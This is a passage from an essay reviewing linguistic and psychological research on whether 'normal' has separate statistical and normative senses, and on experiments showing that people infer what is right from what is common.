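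Bebb uses a stricter test called conjunction reduction, which makes one occurrence of a word carry both of its supposed meanings. If Alba owns a baseball bat and Cassie owns a small flying mammal, it sounds like a joke to say that they both own a bat. Linguists call this effect zeugma. In Bebb's example for "normal", Brian drives a car with four wheels and Diane never exceeds the speed limit, and Bebb calls them both "normal drivers". Brian is normal because most drivers have four-wheeled cars. Diane isn't typical, at least in the UK, so she can only be normal in the sense that she drives as people should. Bebb hears nothing odd in the sentence, which suggests that "normal" has only one meaning.

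However, this test misses some ambiguous words. "Lunch was delicious, but took forever" sounds fine, although "lunch" refers to both the food and the event. Bebb accepts this, but he argues that the test can miss an ambiguous word only if its meanings are related and other words have the same pair of meanings, as "breakfast" and "dinner" do. Linguists call this regular polysemy. Bebb found no other words with both a statistical and a normative sense, so he concludes that we have no reason to think "normal" is ambiguous.

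The thesis also gives a moral argument that "normal" has no purely statistical sense. In Bebb's example, Brad says that gay people aren't normal. When Ellie objects, he explains that he only meant they are a small minority, but she keeps insisting that they are normal. Bebb thinks she is right to do so. If "normal" had a purely statistical sense, he argues, her insistence would be as silly as continuing to deny that someone lives near a bank after learning that the speaker meant a riverbank.

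But even if Brad's remark was literally true, Ellie may be objecting to its suggestion that something is wrong with gay people. In reply, Bebb uses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's idea that an account of a concept should consider what we want the concept to do, and he prefers an account that doesn't give bigots an excuse. This might be a good reason to change how we use "normal", but it isn't evidence about what the word means now.

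### Regularities and rules

In *Back to 'normal'*, Keller (2025) rejects both of Bebb's premises. Keller thinks the sentence about Brian and Diane does jar. It jars more if the speaker first calls them both normal drivers, then mentions Diane's respect for the speed limit, and only then Brian's four wheels.

Another of Keller's examples comes from logic. Denying the antecedent is a common fallacy, as when someone reasons that because rain makes the street wet and it hasn't rained, the street must be dry. Proving by cases, which is valid but less common, means showing that a conclusion follows from every possibility. Keller finds it odd to say, "Denying the antecedent and proving by cases are both normal ways of reasoning." It does sound odd, but perhaps partly because listeners may think a fallacy is not a normal way to reason. Keller concedes that more examples may not settle such disagreements.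 It would help to have many ordinary speakers rate these sentences alongside clear cases such as "bat" and "large".

The argument about regular polysemy relies less on intuitions about how sentences sound. Keller points out that a "regular" financial operation can be a common one or one that meets some standard. The "standard procedure" can be the usual procedure or the one the rules require. "That is the rule here" can describe how things usually go, whereas "these are the rules here" states what people ought to do. "Law" applies both to laws of nature and to the laws of a state.

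Keller explains these pairs of meanings by saying that regularities and rules are both patterns. A regularity is a pattern that things tend to follow, so departures from it are unusual, while a rule is one that people ought to follow, so departures from it are wrong. To be normal is to conform to either kind of pattern. In a city where most drivers run red lights, running one is normal in the first sense but not the second, because it conforms to a regularity but breaks a rule.

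This also avoids a difficulty Bebb raised in his thesis. He considered whether both senses of "normal" might mean meeting a standard, but objected that a standard is hard to define without mentioning normality. A pattern is easier to define. Keller adds that the corresponding words in French, German, Greek and Italian are also ambiguous, as you would expect if the ambiguity has a systematic source.

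Keller is right that other words share these two uses of "normal", but this does not favor two senses over a single mixed notion. People with a mixed notion would presumably also rely on it when they used "regular" and "standard", and speakers of other languages could do the same. Zeugma would be better evidence for two senses, but philosophers disagree about whether they hear it.

We also can't infer from a word's ambiguity how a person arrives at a judgment. Someone who says that lunch was delicious but took forever has both meanings of "lunch" in mind at once, the food and the event. If "normal" is like "lunch", a person could use both of its senses in a single answer.

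### How two senses could produce a blended average

Bebb challenges defenders of two senses to explain why the amounts that people call normal so often fall between the average and the ideal. They can do this without supposing that anyone mixes the two. In Bear and Knobe's survey, the average for television was 4.00 hours a day, the ideal was 2.34 and the normal amount was 3.03. Suppose that 58% of the people who gave a normal amount took the question to be about what is all right, and gave the ideal. The other 42% took it to be about what is usual, and gave the average. The mean answer would be

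0.58 × 2.34 + 0.42 × 4.00 = 3.04

This is almost exactly the observed mean, although nobody in this imaginary group thinks that three hours is normal.

The close match is not evidence that this happened, because the 58% comes from the same three means, and some split would reproduce any mean between the average and the ideal. In the formula N = bI + (1 − b)A, b could be the weight each person gives the ideal or the proportion of people who simply answer with the ideal. Both could produce the same group means.

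This is a general problem in psychology. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) found published claims, based on typical analyses of group averages, that described only a minority of participants, sometimes a tiny one. Yet most of the researchers they surveyed took such claims to be about most participants.

The explanation needs some adjustment to cover all 20 quantities in the survey. The same 30 or so people gave all the normal amounts, but the proportion answering with the ideal would have to be 82% for international conflicts, 24% for calories and 1% for bullying. People would therefore have to switch senses between questions. They might well do so, since we often use the topic to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word is relevant. But it isn't clear why conflicts would make most people think of the normative sense when bullying makes almost nobody think of it. Nor could any split produce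 the normal amounts that lay beyond the average, away from the ideal, though the mixed-notion view also has trouble with these cases.

The experiment with the invented hunting tool is more informative about individuals. In it, 47% of participants chose an intermediate length as normal, compared with the third that Bear and Knobe expected by chance. These participants may have been mixing the average and the ideal.

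But if half the participants were trying to reproduce the average length and half the ideal length, and everyone missed slightly, equally often in either direction, half of each group would miss toward the other group's target. So 50% of the answers would be intermediate even though nobody had mixed the average with the ideal. Many participants were probably guessing, so the similarity between 47% and 50% does little to support the idea of two groups. Still, because two groups could produce intermediate answers without any mixing, such answers don't show that the individuals who gave them were mixing.

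### Whether one person uses both

Wysocki addressed this problem in *Normality: a Two-Faced Concept*. The first two of his four experiments linked judgments of normality to both frequency and goodness. But as he points out, both results could arise if some people judged normality only by frequency and the rest judged it only by goodness.

In the third experiment, Wysocki presented scenarios one after another so that participants could contrast them, and only frequency affected how normal they judged things to be. In the fourth, participants judged scenarios without this contrast, and both frequency and goodness affected individual participants' judgments. The more sensitive someone was to one, the less sensitive they were to the other. Wysocki concludes that people use both frequency and goodness when they consider a case alone, but only one of them when they contrast cases.

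The fourth experiment counts against a fixed division between people who care only about frequency and people who care only about goodness. It is less clear that the experiment shows people mixing the two within a single judgment, because measuring one person's sensitivity to both factors requires several judgments. Someone who took "normal" to mean "usual" in some scenarios and "all right" in others would be sensitive to both overall, even if each judgment involved only one.

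The trade-off doesn't settle this either, because it would appear whether people switch between senses or mix the average and the ideal in different proportions. Using one sense more often means using the other less often, and giving more weight to the average means giving less to the ideal.

The result for contrasted scenarios is hard to explain on either view. If people most readily use a mixed notion, it is surprising that goodness stops mattering as soon as they can compare cases. And if "normal" also has a normative sense, a contrast between something good and something bad ought to bring that sense to mind. Perhaps comparing cases makes people notice that their approval was affecting their judgment, and they correct for it. In that case, they would endorse the statistical sense on reflection.

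An earlier study suggests that the effect of goodness isn't confined to English. Szubert and Wysocki (2010), in *Czy wyjątkowo łamliwe kości są mniej normalne niż wyjątkowo pomocna sąsiadka*, ask whether exceptionally brittle bones are less normal than an exceptionally helpful neighbor. They surveyed 124 people online, in Polish, about seven traits and behaviors, and scored the answers from −2 ("is not normal") to 2 ("is normal"). They had classified each item as good, bad or neutral and checked the classifications by interviewing 22 other people.

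| Trait or behavior | Stated frequency | Value | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being right-handed | 95% of Poles | Neutral | 1.48 |
| Cooking every day for a disabled neighbor | Very few people help like this | Good | 0.86 |
| An opera singer's wide vocal range | 1 in 20,000 | Good | 0.62 |
| Eyes of different colors | 1 in 20,000 | Neutral | 0.48 |
| Watching films from the end | Almost nobody | Neutral | 0.23 |
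| Very brittle bones | 1 in 20,000 | Bad | −0.29 |
| A man painting his nails | Few men | Bad | −0.39 |

Frequency clearly mattered, since right-handedness scored far above everything else. Value mattered too, as rare good items averaged 0.74, rare neutral ones 0.36 and rare bad ones −0.34. The fairest comparison is between the three traits with the same stated frequency of 1 in 20,000. Brittle bones scored well below eyes of different colors, but the singer's voice did not score reliably above the eyes. So the evidence that badness makes a rare trait seem less normal is stronger than the evidence that goodness makes it seem more normal. Whether the person had chosen the behavior or was born with the trait made no reliable difference.

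Szubert and Wysocki argue that their respondents seem to apply both senses of "normal" at once, rather than choosing between two unrelated meanings. By contrast, the Polish word *pociąg* can mean a train or an inclination, and nobody mixes these meanings in a single use. But their argument relies on averages over all the respondents, and Wysocki's later work explains why such averages can't establish that people apply both senses at once.

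People disagreed sharply about each rare item, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.6. If everyone had given a mild answer, from −1 to 1, the standard deviation could hardly have been more than 1. The two-senses view explains the disagreement about the singer and the neighbor, who are rare but admirable. It doesn't explain why people disagreed just as much about brittle bones, which are rare and bad and so should be abnormal in either sense. Some respondents may have meant that nothing was wrong with a person with brittle bones.

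### Normality and disease

If people have a distinct notion of the normal, it should help explain other judgments that frequency alone does not. *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease* reports two preregistered experiments on this, with plans recorded in advance. Participants read short descriptions of physical and mental conditions. In the first experiment, whether people judged a condition to be a disease depended on both how common it was and how good or bad it was. But once the researchers controlled for how normal the condition was, its frequency no longer helped predict whether people would call it a disease.

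In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether a condition was normal. This strongly affected judgments of disease, dysfunction and health, much more than frequency did.

These results suggest that frequency affects judgments of disease through judgments of normality, and that "normal" conveys more to people than "common". But they don't show that "normal" expresses a distinct notion that mixes the common with the ideal. If a participant learns that a condition is normal and takes the word in its second, medical sense of "healthy", we would expect them not to call the condition a disease.

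The statistical control in the first experiment has a similar limitation. If people based their ratings of normality partly on whether they already thought of the condition as a disease, controlling for those ratings could remove the effect of frequency even if normality played no causal role. The people who took "normal" to mean common may also have been the ones who counted rarity as a sign of disease. In that case, controlling for normality would remove much of the effect of frequency even though nobody had a mixed notion of normality.

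### Evidence that would decide between mixing and ambiguity

The distribution of individual answers may not show whether people switch between two senses of "normal" or mix them. If people switch, their answers about television should cluster around four hours and around 2.3, and if they mix, around three. But when two groups of equal size each have answers that follow a bell curve of the same width, the combined answers have two peaks only if the centers are more than two standard deviations apart. The average and the ideal for television are 1.66 hours apart, so the standard deviation within each group would have to be below 0.83 hours. People's guesses about how much television others watch probably vary more than that.

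A better test would compare each person's normal amount with their own average and ideal. Suppose Ann thinks people watch five hours a day and that one hour would be best, while Ben's figures are three and two. If Ann says five hours is normal and Ben says two, each has probably used a single sense, but if Ann says three and Ben says 2.5, each has probably mixed the two. The researchers would need to ask the three questions on different days, since people who have just given an average and an ideal may pick a number in between to be consistent.

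Repeated judgments would help identify people who switch. Suppose you think cheating a little on taxes is common but wrong, and you rate how normal it is from 1 to 7. If you mix, you might give it a 4 each time, whereas if you switch, you might give it a 7 one week and a 1 the next, which also averages 4. People may remember their earlier answers, so it would be safer to ask about many different behaviors that they consider equally common and equally wrong.

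Researchers could also state which sense they mean, for example by asking what is normal "in the sense of usual". If the influence of the ideal came from ambiguity, it should then disappear. If it persisted, that would be strong evidence that people mix the common with the ideal. Its disappearance would be less decisive, because Bear and Knobe agree that people can think about frequency alone when they make the effort.

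Some evidence favors mixing, but it comes from research on which amounts people think of first, not on what they judge to be normal. In that research, multiplying frequency and goodness predicted people's answers better than adding them. Adding resembles switching, since either factor can be enough without the other.

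## The view that people infer what is right from what is common

Suppose you start a new job and notice that everyone washes their own mug. You will probably conclude that you are supposed to wash yours. If a colleague then tells you that the dishwasher broke this morning, you can drop that conclusion without doubting what you saw. On the inference account, this is how people usually get from the common to the right. They distinguish what people do from what people should do, but they have some reason, often unspoken, to treat common behavior as a sign of right behavior.

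The account has to explain why people infer what is right from what is common. Psychologists have suggested that people assume a practice is common because it suits the things involved, that they treat a group's habits as its rules, and that they find it safest to side with the majority. All three explanations could be true, perhaps for different behaviors.

### Why people give roses

Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, argue that people infer what is right from what is common because of the quick explanations they give for everyday facts. If you ask someone why people give roses on Valentine's Day, they will probably answer with whatever comes to mind, which is mostly features of roses, such as their beauty and sweet smell. The history of the flower trade provides a better answer but is harder to recall. As Valentine's Day became popular, businesses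 needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with a milder February. Tworek and Cimpian use the term "inherence bias" for the tendency to explain things by their own features instead of their history or circumstances.

Such an explanation makes the custom seem inevitable. If people give roses because roses are beautiful, it is hard to imagine them giving anything else, and a custom that seems inevitable can easily seem right. Someone who knows about the import business can imagine shops selling a different flower, so to them the custom looks more like an accident. Tworek and Cimpian think each step makes the next more likely, not certain.

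They tested this in five studies with 629 people. In the first, 122 adults in the United States read six passages in the style of press releases about common practices, such as eating pizza (94% of Americans) and driving to work (88%). Participants rated from 1 to 9 whether so many people should do this, or whether it was good that they did. They also rated their agreement with 15 explanations that appealed to inherent features, for example that toothpaste has a mint flavor because the tingle makes teeth feel clean. People who agreed more with these explanations also approved more of the practices. The correlation was 0.30, so differences in the bias accounted for about 9% of the differences in approval. The correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for education, intelligence, political views and belief that the world is just. A later attempt to repeat the study with 74 people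 found a correlation of only 0.18, which could be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a correlation of 0.30.

The second study, with 112 adults, checked whether the correlation could arise because some people agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. Participants judged six typical behaviors, such as giving roses on Valentine's Day, and six atypical ones, such as giving sweaters. People with more of the bias approved more of the typical behaviors but not of the atypical ones. The relationship was weak. On a 100-point scale, a person one standard deviation above the mean in bias would rate typical behaviors about 5 points higher than a person one standard deviation below it. The relationship was somewhat stronger in a preregistered replication with 168 people. But the pattern did not appear when Tworek and Cimpian used behaviors that differed less in how common they were.

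The researchers then tested whether changing people's explanations changes what they approve of. They gave 132 adults a mock questionnaire full of strongly worded historical explanations, such as that we give flowers because florists advertise well. Another 135 adults read similar facts without any explanation. Those who read the historical explanations approved less of pizza, driving and the other practices, with an average of 5.45 on the nine-point scale against 5.78. The difference is small, and the explanations may not have caused all of it. Tworek and Cimpian note that the questionnaire also makes people trust their first thoughts less, which might make them slower to endorse anything.

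An experiment with 48 children aged four to seven was more precise, because the children judged the same facts that the experimenter had explained. The experimenter told them six familiar facts, such as that brides wear white, and explained three by inherent features (white is really bright) and three by history (an important queen wore white, so everyone started doing it). After each explanation, the children said whether the fact was good, whether it was the way things should be, and whether it would be bad if things were different. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged 0.74 after inherent explanations and 0.66 after historical ones. The children were also less likely to think a fact was unchangeable after a historical explanation, which accounted for part of the difference in approval.

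"Really bright" may just sound like praise for white dresses, so the researchers asked 22 of the children how fun each fact was. The difference in approval remained after they adjusted for the answers, though only just.

In both experiments the practices were equally common whichever explanation people heard. The results therefore show that people judge a common practice partly by why they think it exists, as the inference account predicts, but not how much of their approval came from the practice being common. The children's approval of facts with a historical explanation was still 0.66 out of 1, so most of their approval did not depend on hearing an inherent explanation from the experimenter, though they may have thought of some inherent explanations themselves.

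### What a zebra's stripes are for

People also explain common features by their purpose. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022), in *How “is” shapes “ought” for folk-biological concepts*, argue that this is how people form ideas of what animals should be like. If most zebras have stripes, people suppose that stripes do something for zebras, such as hiding them from predators. They then use that purpose as a standard. A zebra without stripes would be worse at hiding, so zebras should have stripes. People thus hold the further premise needed to cross Hume's gap, which is that animals' common features are usually common because they are useful.

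People are selective about which purposes they accept. Many adults agree that kangaroos have long tails for balance, but most deny that people have noses to hold up their glasses, even though noses do hold up glasses. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo hold that an explanation by purpose works only if the feature's usefulness helped bring the feature about through a predictable process. Natural selection is such a process, and so is design by a creator, for people who believe in one.

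They tested the idea in four studies with 591 people. A feature's frequency affected whether participants explained it by a purpose, how typical they found animals that had it, and whether they thought the animals should have it. The first study was a limited test because many ratings were already near the top of the scale. The second study also varied how the feature had become frequent. Participants were less inclined to say that the feature was there for a purpose when its usefulness had played no part in making it frequent. The last two studies changed the purpose directly, which affected how frequent participants expected the feature to be, how typical they found it, and whether they thought the animals should have it. These effects again depended on the feature's history.

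This is good evidence that people respond to more than frequency. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo also cite earlier findings that children and adults think something is probably wrong with a dog that doesn't bark, but not with a dog that doesn't wear a collar, even though most dogs wear one.

However, the "should" in these judgments is limited. A zebra without stripes is badly equipped, but it hasn't done anything wrong. Tworek and Cimpian asked about pizza and driving to work to avoid practices that other theories of moral judgment already cover. Both sets of studies show how people could infer that something common is good or suitable. To reason the same way about lying or cheating, people would have to suppose that these are common because they serve a good purpose, which they may be much less willing to do.

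### Habits, rules and majorities

A newcomer to a group can often learn its rules only by watching. Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, gives the example of a visitor to a foreign restaurant who doesn't know whether to tip and so copies the other diners. Deutchman draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory that people follow a social norm only if they expect others to follow it and to approve of it. If that is right, a widely shared habit is evidence of a rule, because the rule would not last if few people followed it.

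The visitor has inferred an injunctive norm, but may still think that tipping is a bad way to pay waiters. To conclude that leaving a tip is right, the visitor would also have to believe that people should follow local rules. People readily believe this about harmless customs, but when a custom is harmful, a person might accept that the rule exists and still reject the rule.

*Why Do People (Not) Engage in Social Distancing?* (Norton, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes an evolutionary theory of why people might adopt the group's view as their own. When two people quarrel, bystanders take sides, and for most of human history anyone on the smaller side risked punishment, exclusion from the group or even death. People would have benefited from predicting which side most others would join, and others' public behavior offered clues. According to the theory, part of our moral psychology evolved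 to track what others do and make us feel that the majority is right, so that we join it without having to calculate.

Norton and colleagues tested this against other explanations by surveying 152 Australians between June and August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants estimated what percentage of people in the country were following four health recommendations, such as washing their hands and keeping their distance. They also rated how strictly they themselves followed the first two, how wrong and how shameful it would be not to comply, and how serious the disease was. Participants who thought others were complying reported complying more themselves. Norton and colleagues concluded that this was at least partly because participants took other people's caution as a sign that the disease was dangerous.

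If so, people were using what others did as evidence of a fact, as you might take an umbrella because everyone outside is carrying one. They could then work out for themselves that putting others at risk would be wrong, without needing an instinct to join the larger side. The survey can't establish this, because people who already thought the disease was serious may have both complied and assumed that others did. A pandemic is also a poor test of the side-taking theory, which is about disputes between people.

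The theory predicts that the habits of one's own group should matter most, since those are the people one has to side with. In *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, Goldring and Heiphetz found something like this. Participants expected a character to infer that behaviors common in the character's own group were especially moral, but how common the behaviors were in another group made no difference. This fits the tipping example equally well, since a group's habits are evidence of its own rules and not of other groups' rules. Participants were also predicting another person's inferences, which may differ from their own.

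### From approved to common

If you saw a notice asking staff to wash their own mugs, you would probably expect most of them to do it. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), in *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, report that people make inferences in both directions between what is common and what is right. Participants told that a behavior was common tended to infer that it was morally required, and those told that it was morally required tended to infer that it was common. Information about how common a behavior was also influenced participants' own moral judgments.

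Eriksson and colleagues think people make these inferences because they automatically associate what is common with what is moral. They used the implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort words into categories when two ideas share a response key. Faster sorting suggests a closer mental link between the ideas, and they found a strong link between "common" and "moral". In recall tasks, participants also tended to misremember statements about what people do as statements about what people ought to do, or the reverse.

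An automatic association between what is common and what is right would explain why people are so quick to infer one from the other, but not why they sometimes draw the opposite conclusion. For example, a notice asking visitors not to feed the ducks suggests that quite a few do. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024) found a similar exception in the six studies of *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*. Participants who learned that someone had been praised for a moral act inferred that the act was less common and that people were less obliged to do it.

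If people simply associated approval with how common an act is, praise should have made the act seem more common. Participants seem instead to have asked themselves why anyone would bother to praise it. They did expect praise to make a behavior more likely in future, so they distinguished how common an act is now from how common it might become. This pattern is easier to explain as reasoning than as association.

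### What children conclude

Children start to treat what people do as what people should do before they know much about the rules of their society. Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello had three-year-olds watch an adult perform an unfamiliar action and then watch a puppet do it differently. Nobody had told the children that there was a correct way. As Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) summarize the research, children protested at the puppet more if they had seen the adult act intentionally than if the adult had done the same thing unintentionally. In other experiments, children protested when someone left out steps they had seen before, even though they knew the steps were unnecessary.

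The children had seen the action only once, so it is odd to call this an inference from what is common. More likely, they took an adult's deliberate action as an example of how people do it. Their weaker protest after an unintentional action supports this, because an accident is a bad guide to local custom. Li and colleagues also describe evidence that children who watch people get a reward out of a device are more likely to copy a method that several people use. But a child who wants the reward has a good reason to copy the popular method without thinking it is the right one, so the protests are better evidence of a belief about rules.

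Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho asked older children and adults about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, which differed in harmless ways, such as what they ate or which toys they played with. Participants judged individuals who did or did not conform, such as a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought individuals should behave like the rest of their group and it was bad if they didn't. This tendency declined with age, and adults did not show it.

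Some of the children's explanations sounded like appeals to rules. In a similar example that Cecilia Heyes describes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, children learned that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed", although nobody had mentioned any rule about music.

*Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, by Foster-Hanson and colleagues, reports studies in which 747 people, including children aged four to nine and adults, saw members of invented kinds of animals and invented social groups that did not behave like the others. The children said that this was wrong for both the animals and the people. Children may assume that groups of people have rules, but animals don't make rules for one another, so at least some of these judgments must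 come from a more general idea that members of a category should be like the category.

The judgments depended on how participants saw the individuals in the pictures. This is reasonable, since you can infer little about how a species should behave from a habit shared by a few animals unless you take those animals to be representative. It is less clear what the children meant by "wrong". We also say that something is wrong with a car that won't start, and a child might say the same of an odd animal without blaming it.

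The studies of invented groups can't show how children treat behaviors they already know about. Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptive norms influence children’s injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, tested this in two preregistered studies with 234 American children aged six to nine. In the first, children learned that a behavior was relatively common or uncommon. The behaviors were ones that broke or followed conventions, precautions against COVID-19, and personal preferences. The children then rated whether people should do the behavior, how moral it was, whether they would do it themselves, and whether someone should get into trouble over it. Even six-year-olds' ratings depended on how common the behavior was, except when it was a personal preference.

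The exception makes sense if children use commonness as evidence of a rule. Even if most people prefer vanilla ice cream to chocolate, there is no rule against preferring chocolate. In his dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the research, Deutchman suggests that what others do has a special influence on beliefs about behaviors with social consequences. But the Hibbles' foods and toys look very much like personal preferences, and children did disapprove of a Hibble with the wrong toys. This may be because Roberts, Gelman and Ho presented each preference as characteristic of a named group, which would make it look more like a custom.

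In the second study, Deutchman and colleagues asked each child for ratings before and after revealing how common the behavior was. They had predicted that the children would change their ratings, but the children did not do so consistently. When ratings did change, the size of the change depended on the behavior, how common it was and which question the children were answering. The average ratings still differed depending on whether the children had heard that the behavior was common or uncommon. The information may have changed individual children's ratings too little for the study to detect reliably, or the children may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given. The evidence that commonness influences children's judgments is stronger than the evidence that it changes a judgment a child has already made.

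Tworek and Cimpian found another sign that explanations matter to children. They asked 80 children aged four to seven about four familiar facts, such as that money is green, and separately about their explanations of other facts, such as that birthday cakes have candles. The more the children favored inherent explanations, the more they thought things were as they should be, with a correlation of 0.45, larger than the one for adults. However, the measure of how much children favored inherent explanations also included whether it would be okay to stop putting candles on cakes if everyone agreed. That is close to asking how things should be, so it could inflate the correlation. But the result held when the researchers counted only the children's ratings of inherent explanations.

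In their experiment about brides and other familiar facts, older children were less likely than younger ones to think that things should be as they are. Roberts, Gelman and Ho found a similar decline with age. But adults still make the inference. In experiments by Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) and others, information about what is common changed adults' moral judgments too. Adults may have learned that groups differ in many ways that don't matter. If so, a Hibble's choice of toys would give them no reason to disapprove, but news about how many people cheat on their taxes might still affect their moral judgments.

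### One idea or two

On Bear and Knobe's view, a child moves from what is common to what is right through a single, undifferentiated idea of the normal. A child who sees that Hibbles play with certain toys forms an idea of how a normal Hibble behaves, and this idea already includes something about how Hibbles should behave, so the child doesn't have to infer it. On the inference account, the child believes that Hibbles play with these toys, assumes that groups have rules about such things, and concludes that a Hibble who plays with other toys is breaking a rule. This explanation doesn't require an undifferentiated idea of the normal.

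Many of the findings fit both this view and the view that people have a mixed notion of the normal. If people have a mixed notion, learning that a behavior is common should make it seem more normal and therefore better, and learning that it is good should make it seem more normal and therefore more common. Eriksson and colleagues found that people make both inferences. But people could also make them without a mixed notion, by relying on two separate beliefs, that groups tend to approve of their own habits and that most people avoid doing wrong.

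Inference could also explain the mistakes in recall, which at first look like better evidence for a mixed notion because it is easy to confuse things you never stored separately. People often remember something they inferred as something they were told. If you read that a man put up his umbrella, you may later remember reading that it was raining. In the same way, a participant who inferred that a common behavior was required could easily misremember the inference as part of the text.

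Heyes writes that children and adults "conflate" the common with the required. Most of these studies don't support so strong a claim, because children who disapprove of an unusual Hibble may still know that being unusual is different from breaking a rule. To establish conflation, researchers would have to show that children can't tell the two apart, for example by asking about an unusual act that everyone allows. Perhaps the best evidence from children for Bear and Knobe's view is the research on what first comes to mind, in which children, unlike adults, favored better tools even when asked for a random one. But that research concerns which tool a child thinks of, not what the child considers right.

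The decline with age fits Bear and Knobe's idea that separating the common from the ideal takes some discipline, which adults would have more of. It also fits the inference account, which says that children gradually learn the exceptions to a rule of thumb. The inference account handles the exceptions better, because it explains why an accidental action is a weaker guide than a deliberate one, why children care less about what is common when it comes to personal preferences, and why praise makes an act seem rare. A mixed notion is compatible with these results but doesn't predict them.

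Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo's work suggests that both accounts may be partly right. In their model, how common a feature is can affect whether people think an animal should have it, both through their explanation of the feature and through their idea of a typical animal, which is partly an ideal. People's explanations and typicality judgments both predicted whether they thought an animal should have a feature. A person might therefore work out what a feature is for when they first notice it, and afterwards just compare new animals with the typical one.

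An experiment to separate the accounts would have to vary how common a behavior is and why, and measure judgments of both normality and rightness. Suppose participants read about a town where either 90% or 10% of households burn their garden waste, while the rest compost it. Half the participants learn that the residents tried both methods and kept the one they thought best. The other half learn that a supplier sent each household either an incinerator or a compost bin, chosen by lottery. In the lottery version, the number of households that burn their waste is not evidence of whether burning is a good idea or whether the town approves of it.

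| Account | Residents chose the method | A lottery decided |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Burning seems more acceptable at 90% than at 10% | Little or no difference |
| Mixed notion | Burning seems more acceptable at 90% than at 10% | Burning still seems more acceptable at 90% |

How to interpret the results would depend on the judgments of normality. If burning seemed more normal at 90% even after a lottery, but no more acceptable, then people's sense of the normal could not be what leads them from thinking a behavior common to thinking it right. If it seemed both more normal and more acceptable, that would support Bear and Knobe, especially if participants agreed that the lottery gave them no information about whether burning was a good idea. If it seemed neither more normal nor more acceptable, the experiment would not distinguish between the two views, because a mixed notion of normality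 might itself take account of why a behavior is common.

Asking some participants to answer quickly would be useful, because a mixed notion should influence quick answers most. Testing both children and adults would help explain the decline with age. If young children ignored the lottery and older ones took it into account, children might be learning to separate two ideas they had once treated as one. If even the youngest took it into account, it would be hard to maintain that children start with a single idea.

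## How much commonness changes moral judgment, and in which direction

Most researchers have run a simpler experiment than the one with the lottery. They change how common a behavior seems, usually without saying why it is common, and ask people how moral it is. Psychologists use the term "common-is-moral effect" for the tendency to judge the same behavior more moral when it is common than when it is rare. Studies mostly find this effect for behavior that people disapprove of, though it can be tiny, but their results conflict for good behavior.

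### A game of giving and keeping

Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, tested for the effect in nine experiments. Participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared pot. Suppose four players get $20 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone puts in everything, each ends up with $40. If one player keeps the $20 while the others put in everything, that player ends up with $50 and the others with $30. If everyone keeps the money, each ends up with $20.

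Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers varied how common generous and selfish choices were. After every round, participants judged whether the choices were right or wrong and whether the players who made them should lose some of their winnings. They judged generous choices more moral than selfish ones, but they judged both kinds more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made them. The frequency of selfish choices also affected how willing participants were to spend their own money on punishing selfishness, so the effect was not limited to their ratings.

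Participants might have tolerated common selfishness only because it took less advantage of anyone. In the example above, a player who keeps the money while the others contribute ends up $20 ahead of them, but if everyone keeps the money, nobody is ahead. That explanation can't account for the result for generous choices. A player who contributes alone ends up with $10 while the others have $30, so anyone who judged by sacrifice or unfairness should have admired the rare generous player most. Lindström and colleagues found the opposite, so the result for generous choices is better evidence that commonness itself matters.

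*Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality* reports three experiments, with 905 people in total, on how commonness and unequal outcomes together affect moral judgment. Participants judged unequal payoffs more harshly than equal ones, but they judged the same gap in payoffs less harshly when it resulted from a common action than from a rare one. Their intentions to punish followed the same pattern. So the smaller inequality that common selfishness sometimes causes does not fully explain why people tolerate it.

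Participants in the experiments by Lindström and colleagues also judged common behavior faster than rare behavior, which the researchers take as a sign that these judgments need less mental effort. But practice could also make participants faster, because when most players are selfish, for example, participants judge more selfish choices. The researchers also found that social impact theory, a classic model of conformity, could explain the judgments. In this theory, a group's influence grows with its size, but each additional person adds less than the one before. This suggests that people adopt moral judgments from a majority in much the same way as they adopt its behavior.

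### What people think and what they expect others to think

Someone who calls a common choice moral might only mean that other people would accept it. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues asked separately whether a behavior was moral and whether others would accept it. They ran a pilot and five more studies, with 2,671 people in all. In the five studies after the pilot, participants read about behaviors such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch and wearing socks with sandals, and rated each on 100-point scales. After answering ten trivia questions, they read the same descriptions again, this time learning that either 20% or 80% of the people in the story were doing the behavior, and rated them again.

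The table shows how much the ratings changed, in standard deviations, across the five studies combined. By psychologists' usual conventions, 0.8 is a large effect and 0.2 is a small one.

| Rating | After "80% do it" | After "20% do it" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people would approve | 0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | 0.47 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| How moral the participant thinks it is | 0.01 (could be chance) | −0.08 |
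| How likely the participant would be to do it | 0.08 | −0.12 |

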